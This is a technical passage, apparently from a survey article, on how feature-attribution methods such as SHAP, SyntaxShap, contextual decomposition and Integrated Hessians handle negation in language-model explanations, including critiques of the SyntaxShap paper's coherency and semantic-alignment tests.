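Putting the blank at the end creates two mismatches, because the method compares "not" with "a" and "a" with the blank. The final "a" can get part of the score even though it occurs in both sentences. In a longer sentence, the method would mismatch nearly every word after "not". The blank also occupies the position from which the model makes its prediction.

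Replacing "not" with the blank keeps the other words aligned, but the baseline is no longer the affirmative sentence, and the model may react to the blank itself. If the blank alone lowers the logit of "bird" from 9 to 8, "not" gets a score of −1 instead of −2. The researcher can detect this by also running the model on the affirmative sentence.

A third option is to use a real word with as many tokens as "not", as in "A robin is also a". Both sentences are then natural, but "also" has its own meaning, so the score measures the effect of "not" relative to "also".

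Explaining each sentence separately avoids the subtraction but not the matching problem. If "not" gets the highest score in the negated sentence, every other word moves down one place in the ranking, even if its score hasn't changed. It is better to rank only the shared words and report the score of "not" separately.

### The opposite requirement: stable explanations

Much of the research on explanation methods starts from nearly the opposite expectation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposes that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Its measure looks for the nearby input that changes the explanation *e* most, relative to the size of the edit:

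$$\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\ \frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The measure suits inputs that can vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. The paper acknowledges that it may not suit discrete inputs, and words are discrete. If the size of an edit is judged by wording alone, inserting "not" is about as small an edit as a sentence allows, so a robust method's explanation should barely change.

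For text, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms. They avoided the alignment problem by excluding paraphrases, which change too many words at once. They looked for the replacements that changed the explanation most without changing the classifier's prediction. For BERT on short reviews, replacing one word reduced the rank correlation between the old and new scores from 1 to 0.80 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for a plain gradient method.

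Yang and colleagues interpret this as instability in the methods. But the same six researchers had warned a year earlier, in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, that the model itself may have started to rely on different words. An unchanged verdict does not rule that out.

*ExSum* (2022) gives an example of a justified change in explanation. A decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to its input, first checks whether one feature is above a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features. Correct explanations of the two inputs will then differ. The word "not" could similarly change which features a language model uses.

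A useless method can also be perfectly stable, since it can give the same explanation for every input, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out. The paper also shows that reducing a method's sensitivity in an appropriate way can make it more accurate, so stability and accuracy do not always conflict. How stable a faithful method can be depends partly on the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that several methods, including SHAP, are more certain to give similar explanations for similar inputs when the model's output changes smoothly.

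### Measuring change in the output instead of the text

The two requirements conflict only if a "small change" means a small change to the text. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose that an explanation method should be as sensitive to a change in the input as the model is. They tested this by adding a constant to every pixel in images of handwritten digits and adjusting the first layer of a second network to cancel it. After that layer, the two networks performed identical calculations, so their explanations should have matched. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gave different scores for the two networks, but the scores were identical when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data.

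Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combine both requirements in one measure for image classifiers. They alter an image, for example by flipping it or changing its contrast, and check whether the classifier's verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation should too, after undoing any flip or rotation. If the verdict changes, so should the explanation. They score the two requirements separately and combine them:

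$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}} \times 100\%$$

A method whose explanations never change has a sensitivity of zero, so its combined score is also zero. The same approach would work for negation pairs, although it relies on the weaker rule when the verdict stays the same.

A verdict can hide a large change in the logits. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logits *h*:

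$$\frac{\lVert (e(x)-e(x'))/e(x)\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and a higher score means a less stable method. Another version divides by the change in the model's activations. If adding "not" changes the activations but leaves the answer the same, this version allows the explanation to change too. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect score of 0 in both versions.

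Infidelity, the other measure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, does not have this weakness. It treats the attributions as a prediction of how much the output will change after an edit, and averages the squared error over many edits. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

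where *I* is the edit and φ is the list of attributions. If the only edit is to remove "not", and each feature records whether a word is present, the error is $(\phi_{\text{not}} - [f(x)-f(x')])^2$. When the negation has no effect on the output, the best score for "not" is 0. When it lowers the logit of "bird" by 2, the best score is −2, and a method that gives −0.5 has an error of 2.25. The formula thus rewards stability or change according to what the model does.

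A test that compares an explanation with the effect of deleting a single word has a weakness, because measuring that effect is already an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out has no error on this test by definition, and any other method does well only by agreeing with it. Ju and colleagues found the same problem in related tests that remove or replace several words. They could make any of three attribution methods come out best by choosing how to alter the words.

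## How does the SyntaxShap test on negation pairs work, and what did it find?

Amara and colleagues used negation pairs to compare SyntaxShap, their variant of the Shapley value that accounts for a sentence's grammar, with several other attribution methods. They scored the methods on several measures. Div@10 measures how well the highest-scoring words preserve the model's prediction. Coherency measures whether the explanations of a pair are more alike when the model predicts the same next word for both sentences. Semantic alignment measures how much importance a method assigns to the negation when the prediction doesn't reflect it.

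### How SyntaxShap scores a word

SyntaxShap starts with a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. A standard program, spaCy, produces the tree. For the unfinished sentence "A robin is not", the first level contains the verb "is", the second contains "robin" and "not", which depend on "is", and the third contains "A", which depends on "robin".

The tree limits which subsets of words, or coalitions, the method uses. A coalition that contains a word from one level must also contain every word from the levels above. The allowed coalitions at level *l* are therefore

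$$\mathfrak{S}_l = \{\,X_{<l} \cup \sigma \;:\; \sigma \subseteq X_l\,\}$$

where $X_l$ is the set of words at that level and $X_{<l}$ is the set of all words above it. To score word *i*, SyntaxShap takes the allowed coalitions that contain neither the word itself nor anything from a lower level. It adds the word to each of them and averages the change in *f*, the probability of the predicted next token:

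$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{S}\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of coalitions. "Not" has three: the empty coalition, "is", and "robin is". "Robin" also has three, "A" has five, and "is" has only the empty coalition. An ordinary Shapley value would use all eight subsets of the other three words for each word.

This saves a lot of computation on long sentences, because ordinary Shapley values require more than 10 million comparisons for a sentence of 20 words. They require only 80 for a sentence of five words, and the negation sentences average 5.5 tokens, so speed is no reason to prefer SyntaxShap here.

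The restriction also means that SyntaxShap never compares the complete sentence with the same sentence without "not", which is the comparison a negation pair is meant to provide. None of the three coalitions for "not" contains "A", because "A" is on a lower level. The same happens in any sentence with words on a lower level than its negation.

A second version, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level. Amara and colleagues assume that words near the top of the tree matter more, since they usually include the verb and its subject. This version halves the scores of "robin" and "not" and cuts the score of "A" to a third.

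### The missing axiom

Shapley values satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs for the whole sentence and for no words. Its counterpart in integrated gradients is completeness. SyntaxShap does not satisfy this axiom, but it still gives a word with no effect a score of zero, and its scores for the sum of two models are still the sums of the scores for each model. Words that play identical roles get equal scores only if they are on the same level.

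SyntaxShap violates the efficiency axiom because it restricts which coalitions of words it uses. Amara and colleagues instead blame the fact that adding a word can lower a language model's output, but ordinary Shapley values satisfy the axiom for such models too. A small example shows the effect of the restriction. Suppose a model's output doesn't depend on "A" or "not". The probability of its predicted word is 0.48 when the input contains both "robin" and "is", 0.18 when it contains "is" without "robin", and 0 otherwise.

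| Method and sentence | is | robin | A | not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, "A robin is" | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | | 0.48 |
| Shapley, "A robin is not" | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| SyntaxShap, "A robin is" | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 | | 0.33 |
| SyntaxShap, "A robin is not" | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

The ordinary Shapley values add up to 0.48 and are the same for both sentences, as they should be for a model that ignores "not". The SyntaxShap values do not add up to 0.48, and they change when "not" is added. In the affirmative sentence, "robin" has two coalitions, where its effects are 0 and 0.30, so its average is 0.15. In the negated sentence it has a third coalition, "is not", where its effect is again 0.30, so the average rises to 0.20. "Robin" now ranks above "is", although the model uses both words the same way as before.

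The proof by Dasgupta and colleagues that SHAP cannot give identical scores to different outputs relies on the total, so it does not apply to SyntaxShap. SyntaxShap's explanations for a negation pair may also differ because of the shape of the tree. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) describe the general problem in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*. Editing a sentence affects its explanation indirectly by changing the prediction, but an edit that changes the number or position of the tokens also affects the explanation directly. They consider separating the two effects a major challenge and recommend editing single tokens.

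### Do the top-scoring words preserve the prediction?

The first comparison does not use the pairs as pairs. For each sentence, Amara and colleagues kept the half of the words with the highest scores, hid the rest from the model, and recorded how much probability the model's ten original top predictions lost:

$$\text{div@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(f_k(x_i) - f_k(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

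In this formula, $x_i$ is the full sentence, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the shortened one, and $f_k$ is the probability of the token that originally ranked *k*-th. Lower scores are better. The comparison included random scores, LIME and three other methods. FeatureAblation replaces one word at a time and measures the effect, SampleShapley estimates ordinary Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and Partition groups words that interact strongly. These are the scores on the negation sentences, averaged over four random seeds.

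| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| FeatureAblation | 0.594 | 0.239 |
| SampleShapley | 0.684 | 0.251 |
| Partition | 0.599 | 0.462 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.273 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.259 |

On Mistral 7B, the two versions of SyntaxShap came first and were the only methods to beat random scores. On GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, simple ablation came first. SampleShapley was the worst method on one model and the second best on the other. On GPT-2, ablation also beat SyntaxShap on two sets of longer sentences, by a wider margin. On one of them, a collection of general statements, ablation scored 0.257 and SyntaxShap 0.350 (lower is better).

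It is odd that an established method did worse than random numbers, and the measure may be part of the reason. Half of a typical negation sentence is two or three words, and a model may react unpredictably to such fragments. The words with the highest individual scores are also not necessarily the ones that work best together. Even with SyntaxShap-W, which scored best on Mistral 7B, the ten original predictions lost a combined 45 percentage points of probability. How the words were hidden mattered less, since the order of the methods stayed the same when Amara and colleagues replaced the hidden words with random tokens instead of blocking the model's attention to them.

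Div@10 can miss the effect of negation because gains and losses within the top ten cancel. Suppose that hiding "not" lowers "tree" from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises "bird" from 0.1 to 0.4. The model's top prediction has changed from a true completion to a false one, but the sum is still 0.5, so div@10 is zero. Amara and colleagues also report fidelity, which uses only the original top prediction and would show the loss of 0.3. Their third measure, acc@10, counts how many of the top ten tokens stay in the top ten, so it would also miss the change.

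### Coherency

For the coherency test, Amara and colleagues recorded the next token Mistral 7B predicted for each sentence in 267 negation pairs. (They list 534 sentences in the dataset, or 267 pairs, although Kalouli and colleagues count 534 pairs.) In 90 pairs, the model predicted the same token for both sentences. For example, it predicted "super" after both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". In the other 177, it predicted different tokens, such as "died" after "A person has" and "right" after "A person has no".

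For each method, the test then has four steps:

1. Score the words of both sentences.
2. Leave out the negation words, so that both lists have the same length.
3. Replace the scores with ranks.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of ranks, which is 1 if they are identical.

A method's coherency is its average similarity in the first group minus its average in the second. A large positive gap means explanations are more alike when predictions agree. Amara and colleagues report better coherency for both versions of SyntaxShap than for the other methods they tested, including LIME and Partition. They show the gaps in a chart but don't give the values or the order of the remaining methods in the text.

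This is the weaker rule from the previous section, so it shares the flaw that a model can reach the same word in two ways. The count of 90 also depends on how the model chooses its next token. Amara and colleagues define the predicted token as the most probable one, but in their discussion they say the models pick at random among the most probable tokens. If so, a different random seed could move a pair from one group to the other.

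The two groups also differ in a more basic way, because both explanations concern the probability of the same token only when the predictions agree. When the predictions disagree, one explanation is for "died" and the other is for "right", for example, and that alone could produce a gap.

The test also leaves out "not", the word that distinguishes the two sentences, so the score a method gives it has no effect on the method's coherency. The measure can even penalise a faithful explanation. If "not" alone is responsible for a new prediction, and the other words contribute in the same order as before, a faithful explanation has a similarity of 1, which counts against the method because the predictions differ.

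### How much can a cosine of ranks vary?

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two lists by the product of their lengths. Ranks are all positive, so the result is high even for rankings that have nothing in common. If the ranks run from 1 to *n* and the second list is an exact reversal of the first, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} r\,(n+1-r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} r^2} = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)/6}{n(n+1)(2n+1)/6} = \frac{n+2}{2n+1}$$

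For five words this is 7/11, or about 0.64. Unrelated rankings average

$$\frac{n\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2}{n(n+1)(2n+1)/6} = \frac{3(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}$$

which is about 0.82 for five words. A score of 0.8 may look like strong agreement, but with five words it is slightly worse than chance.

The description of the test does not specify whether the ranks start at 1 or 0. Programming languages often count from 0, and starting there changes the two formulas considerably, to $(n-2)/(2n-1)$ and $3(n-1)/(2(2n-1))$.

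| Shared words | Reversed, from 1 | Unrelated, from 1 | Reversed, from 0 | Unrelated, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

If all the sentences have the same length, the compressed scale doesn't change the order of the methods, because the cosine is then a linear function of Spearman's rank correlation. This standard measure is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The compressed scale only makes the gaps between methods look smaller. With five words and ranks starting at 1, a gap of 0.05 in the cosine corresponds to 0.275 in Spearman's correlation.

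However, the sentences vary in length, which can produce a gap by itself. The "mom" pair has four shared words and the "person" pair has three. If a method assigned random scores, the "mom" pair would average 0.83 and the "person" pair 0.86 with ranks starting from 1, but 0.64 and 0.60 with ranks starting from 0. A difference in average length between the two groups could therefore raise or lower a method's coherency, depending on where the program starts its ranks. Spearman's correlation would avoid this because its average for unrelated rankings is always 0.

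Short sentences also make the measure coarse. In the "mom" pair, suppose "mom" is the most important word in the affirmative sentence and the final "a" is second, and the two trade places in the negated sentence. With ranks starting at 1, the similarity falls only from 1 to 0.97, although a reader would regard this as a different explanation. With three words, the same kind of swap gives 0.93, which is halfway from identical to unrelated. "Robin" and "is" swapped in this way in the earlier example, where the model had ignored the negation and only the tree had changed.

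A large sample can compensate for some of this. For random scores on five shared words, the standard deviation of the similarity is about 0.09, so the difference between an average over 90 independent pairs and an average over 177 has a standard error of about 0.012. A difference of more than about 0.03 would then be unlikely to occur by chance. But Kalouli and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, so the pairs are not really independent, and the difference would probably need to be larger than that.

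### Semantic alignment

The last test is about how explanation methods rank the negation word itself. Amara and colleagues collected negated sentences for which the model's prediction was clearly wrong, such as "A father is not a father". They reasoned that a word matters little if its meaning isn't reflected in the prediction, so a good method should rank "not", "no" or "without" low in these sentences.

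They found 22 such sentences for Mistral 7B, far fewer than the 90 pairs with the same next token. If they screened all the negated sentences, the shared word was acceptable after the negation in at least 68 of those 90 pairs, and the model may have interpreted the negation correctly.

SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the *most* important word in more than 80% of the 22 sentences, which is a clear failure by the stated criterion. Amara and colleagues instead conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations, and that people and language models reason differently.

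That conclusion assumes that SyntaxShap was right about these sentences. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, two of the three researchers behind SyntaxShap, had described three possible cases in their earlier paper on rationalization. If an explanation conflicts with a reader's expectations and is known to be accurate, the reader should revise the expectations. If it is inaccurate, a reader who accepts it ends up with a false idea of the model. If nobody knows how accurate it is, the effect is uncertain. The evidence for SyntaxShap's accuracy is mostly its div@10 score, on which it lost half the probability of the original predictions. That score is an average over the whole dataset, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on 22 unusual sentences.

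The expectation is also questionable, because "not" could make "father" much less probable and still leave it the most probable word, as in the earlier example with "bird". A faithful method should reflect that effect. The high ranks could mean that the method was wrong, or that Mistral 7B did react to the negation and the researchers were wrong to expect otherwise. Deleting "not" from each of the 22 sentences and measuring the probability of the predicted word would help show which explanation is right. A difference between human and machine reasoning should be considered as an explanation only after this check.

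SyntaxShap's design may also have contributed. It scores the main verb using a single comparison, between the verb alone and no words at all. "Is" by itself hardly makes "father" likely, so the verb will often score close to zero, leaving one fewer word that could outscore "not".

### The first version found the opposite

Amara and colleagues released an earlier draft with smaller samples before the ACL 2024 conference accepted the paper. The draft used 72 pairs to test coherency, 20 of them with the same next token, and both versions of SyntaxShap again did better than the other methods. It used 15 sentences to test semantic alignment, and the result was nearly the reverse of the later one. Both versions of SyntaxShap ranked the negation third or lower in 80% of the sentences. LIME and ordinary Shapley values did so in 60%, while Partition ranked it first or second in 60%. Amara and colleagues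 interpreted this as a success, because SyntaxShap gave little importance to negations the model had failed to capture.

SyntaxShap's success was modest. In a five-word sentence, a randomly ranked word comes third or lower 60% of the time, the same rate as for LIME and ordinary Shapley values. SyntaxShap's 80% is 12 out of 15 sentences, and random ranking would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

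For the result to reverse, either the later set must have contained mostly different sentences, or the scores or the way of ranking them must have changed. In the first version, at most 3 of the 15 negations ranked first. Adding 7 negations to those 15 without changing their ranks would put at most 10 of the 22 in first place, but "more than 80%" means at least 18.

The two versions show that neither a low nor a high rank counts against SyntaxShap under this criterion. A low rank for an ignored negation was taken as evidence that SyntaxShap reflects the model, and a high rank as evidence that the model differs from people. A test of an explanation method needs some result that would count against the method, and the researchers have to name it in advance.

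### Later work

Later publications have mostly described SyntaxShap or dealt with other kinds of output. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) suggests extending it to longer texts by treating each sentence as a unit. Amara and colleagues had considered this but warned that it might lose connections between sentences. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a method for code that combines token scores into scores for larger parts, such as functions.

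Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, who created SyntaxShap, also present ConceptX in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025). ConceptX explains a model's whole response instead of its next token. They leave SyntaxShap out of their comparison because it works with the probabilities of single tokens. ConceptX removes or replaces words in the prompt and uses embeddings to measure how similar the new response is to the old one.

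The semantic alignment test could not be run on ConceptX, because ConceptX scores only content words (nouns, verbs, names and adverbs). This excludes "not", "no" and "without", which spaCy normally labels as a particle, a determiner and a preposition, respectively. "Never" is an adverb, so it could qualify. ConceptX also relies on embeddings, which may barely change when two responses differ only by a "not".

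To repeat the original test, researchers can start from the code Amara and colleagues published, which includes the negation sentences as one of its datasets. The code supports only GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both several years old, so researchers would have to add a current model to test one.

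## Can one score per word describe what "not" does?

SyntaxShap and the methods Amara and colleagues compared it with all give each word a single score. This works well for a word that changes the output by about the same amount in any context. But the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates, since it makes "good" count against a film and "bad" count in its favour.

### A two-word example

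Suppose a sentiment model gives a positive output for praise and a negative output for criticism. A researcher runs it on "not good" and on what remains after removing one or both words:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | +1 |
| not | 0 |
| not good | −1 |

An additive explanation gives each word a score and treats the output as the sum of the scores. To match the first three rows, "good" needs a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0. Their sum is 1, but the model's output for "not good" is −1, so no pair of scores matches all four rows.

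*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains that a word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the words are added one at a time in every possible order. Here there are two orders. "Good" raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is 0. "Not" has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 2 if it comes after "good", so its value is −1.

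Leave-one-out removes a single word from the complete text. Removing "good" raises the output from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1. Removing "not" raises it from −1 to +1, so "not" scores −2. These scores add up to −3, but the whole text changes the output by only −1. The totals differ because both scores include the full effect of combining the two words.

The interaction measures that effect separately. It is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither:

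$$\Delta = f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{good}) - f(\text{not}) + f(\text{empty}) = -1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -2$$

| Method | good | not | good and not together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −2 | | −3 |
| Separate effects and interaction | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A reader can reconstruct all four outputs only from the last row. Computing the Shapley values divides the interaction equally between the two words, which changes the score for "good" from +1 to 0 and the score for "not" from 0 to −1.

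Real negation is less regular than this. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports ratings of single words and their negated forms. On average, negation turned positive words into negative expressions, but words with similar ratings could have very different ratings once negated. If the output for "not good" were −0.2 instead of −1, the Shapley values would be 0.4 for "good" and −0.6 for "not", and the interaction would be −1.2. These scores look more sensible than "good: 0", but they still don't show the interaction.

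### What "good: 0" hides

The score of 0 for "good" is the average of two opposite effects. "Good" has a clear positive effect on its own, and removing it changes the model's output by 1. Someone who sees only the score will probably conclude, wrongly, that the word had no effect on the model's output.

A second model, which actually ignores "good", outputs −1 whenever the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values for "not good" are also 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", so the two models get identical explanations. A negation pair would distinguish them, even with one score per word, because it includes the affirmative text, where "good" scores +1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

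The sign of a score can also mislead. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-score methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Masking "never" changes the model's verdict from positive to negative. A positive score for "fails" may correctly describe the word's effect next to "never", but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model treats "fails" as positive in general.

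A single negation pair is not enough to reveal an interaction. If "good" adds 1 to the output and "not" subtracts 2, an additive model gives the right output for both "good" and "not good". The same model fails on "not bad", where "not" would have to add 2. Comparing "The film was good", "The film was not good", "The film was bad" and "The film was not bad" reveals the interaction. All four are natural sentences, whereas the masked versions of "not good" include the fragment "not", which a model may never have had to classify.

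### Would two scores per word be enough?

Transformers may be especially hard to describe by adding up one score per word. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a simplified transformer cannot compute an additive function of its tokens, apart from trivial cases. Attention takes a weighted average of information from the tokens. If every token is "perfect", the average is the same for one copy as for five, whereas a sum would grow with each copy.

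The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers receive, which could in principle let them count the copies. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers on artificial reviews whose sentiment was exactly additive. The models' outputs hardly changed as the number of copies of "perfect" increased.

They propose giving each token two scores, a value *v* for its effect on its own and an importance *s* for its weight relative to the other tokens. The output is then

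$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This method, SLALOM, predicted the effect of deleting random words with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. It still cannot describe the two-word example, because "good" has a value of +1 and "not" a value of 0, and a weighted average of these can never be −1. In SLALOM, one word's importance can reduce another word's influence but can't reverse it. A transformer with several layers can, because its later layers process representations that already combine "not" and "good".

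### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced a method that scores phrases as well as words. It applies to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which were common before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At each step, it multiplies the memory and the new information by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep and how much to add.

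Contextual decomposition splits the network's state *h* at every step *t* into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The first part, β, comes only from the chosen phrase, and γ contains everything that involves other words. The multiplications in the gates make this possible. If a gate is the sum of a phrase part and a remainder, $i_p + i_r$, and the new information is $g_p + g_r$, their product is

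$$(i_p+i_r)(g_p+g_r) = i_p g_p + (i_p g_r + i_r g_p + i_r g_r)$$

The method assigns the first term to β and the terms in brackets to γ. Before multiplying, the network passes its numbers through curved functions such as tanh, which do not split neatly into sums. Murdoch and colleagues divide the result by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be added, much like a Shapley value. With two inputs, the share of the first is

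$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

After the last word, the network's final layer converts β into the phrase's score. To measure a negation, the researchers subtract the scores of the negated part and the negation word from the score of the whole phrase. If "not good" scores −1, "good" scores 1 and "not" scores 0, the result is again −2.

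They tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews in which people have labelled the sentiment of each phrase and each whole review. They searched its training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation from a list of 11, such as "not", "never" and "lacks". Some phrases were positive ("isn't a bad film") and others negative ("isn't very interesting"). Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups, and the interactions for negations were among the strongest of any short phrases. Leave-one-out separated the groups less well, and they overlapped noticeably around zero.

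The other methods in the comparison, including integrated gradients, could not be tested this way because Murdoch and colleagues calculated a phrase's score under them by adding up its words' scores. Subtracting the words' scores again would always leave zero. Leave-one-out can score a phrase by removing all of it at once, but in the two-word example the same subtraction gives −1 − (−1) − (−2) = +2. The sign is wrong because each word's score already includes the whole interaction. Consistently reversing the sign would still keep the groups apart, so it does not explain the overlap.

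The groups come from human labels, so this is partly a test of plausibility. The LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, so it probably mishandled some negations, and a faithful method should place those in the wrong group. The researchers plot the result but don't measure the overlap. They conclude that the network learned a negation mechanism, but a network that had memorised "not good" as a fixed phrase would have the same interaction.

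Their other comparisons show that whether a score is right depends on what it is supposed to mean. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Murdoch and colleagues consider this a failure of the other methods. But leave-one-out also gives "good" a negative score in "not good", and that score is correct because removing "good" makes the output less negative. Leave-one-out measures a word's effect in its context, whereas contextual decomposition measures what the word contributes by itself.

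The difference also appeared in longer passages. The researchers looked for reviews in which a third to two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole, and measured how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, a plain gradient method 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

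### Integrated Hessians and "not bad"

Contextual decomposition relies on the structure of particular networks, and Janizek and colleagues point out that it is hard to extend to attention. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, works for any network whose output changes smoothly, including a transformer. It applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives a score for word *i*, and the second measures how much word *j* contributed to that score. For two different features,

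$$\Gamma_{i,j} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

where *x*′ is the baseline. The second derivative measures whether changing one feature alters the effect of changing the other. In an additive model it is zero. It is also zero almost everywhere in networks built from a common component called ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight lines, so Janizek and colleagues replace this component with a smooth approximation before computing the explanation.

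The values of Γ, including each feature's term with itself, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is a version of the completeness property. But they do not always isolate an interaction as cleanly as the earlier calculation. A smooth formula for the two-word example is $f(n,g) = g - 2ng$, where *n* and *g* go from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" are added. Its mixed second derivative is −2, and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ is −0.5 in each direction. The remaining terms are +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". Half of the −2 interaction is therefore included in the words' individual terms, and "not" gets a negative term although it has no effect alone.

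Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One was DistilBERT, a small transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The other was a convolutional network trained from scratch, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. On the Stanford reviews, DistilBERT's accuracy was about 0.91 and the convolutional network's was about 0.82.

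| | DistilBERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on "this movie was not bad" | Positive, 98.2% confidence | Negative, 97.6% confidence |
| Main interactions | Positive between "not" and "bad" | Mostly negative, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad" |

The explanations fit the networks' predictions and suggest why the second network was wrong. Some of this agreement is automatic because, if the baseline outputs are close to neutral, completeness forces the terms to sum to a positive total in one case and a negative total in the other. But completeness does not require DistilBERT's positive interaction to fall on "not" and "bad". This placement is good evidence about the sentence, but a single sentence cannot establish that DistilBERT handles negation correctly in general.

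Positive interactions can also arise without negation. Janizek and colleagues found that when a review used several negative adjectives about the same film, the adjectives interacted positively. The first makes the review negative, and each additional adjective makes less difference, so their joint effect is weaker than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who wants to attribute the interaction in "not bad" to negation should therefore check that it is larger than the interaction in a phrase such as "dull, bad".

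### Shapley interactions

The two-word calculation used an empty text as its starting point. In "The film was not good", the interaction between "not" and "good" may depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all subsets *T* of the other words:

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{(n-2-t)!\;t!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[f(T\cup ij) - f(T\cup i) - f(T\cup j) + f(T)\big]$$

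Here *n* is the number of words in the sentence and *t* is the number in the subset. For the five-word sentence, there are eight subsets of "The", "film" and "was".

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negation and the sentiment word, and that a network without a detectable interaction "needs fixing". They are using the explanation to judge the model, whereas the test is usually used to judge the explanation method. This is reasonable only if the method would have detected an interaction had there been one.

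Researchers disagree about how to combine interactions with single-word scores. The original index keeps the Shapley values for individual words, so the scores in the two-word example are 0, −1 and −2. They total −3 because the method counts the interaction twice, once within the two Shapley values and once as the pair's own score. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this double counting with the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives each word its effect when added to an empty text and puts everything else into the pairs. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses a different correction, k-Shapley values. Both corrections give +1, 0 and −2 in the two-word example, but they can differ on longer texts, where three or more words may interact.

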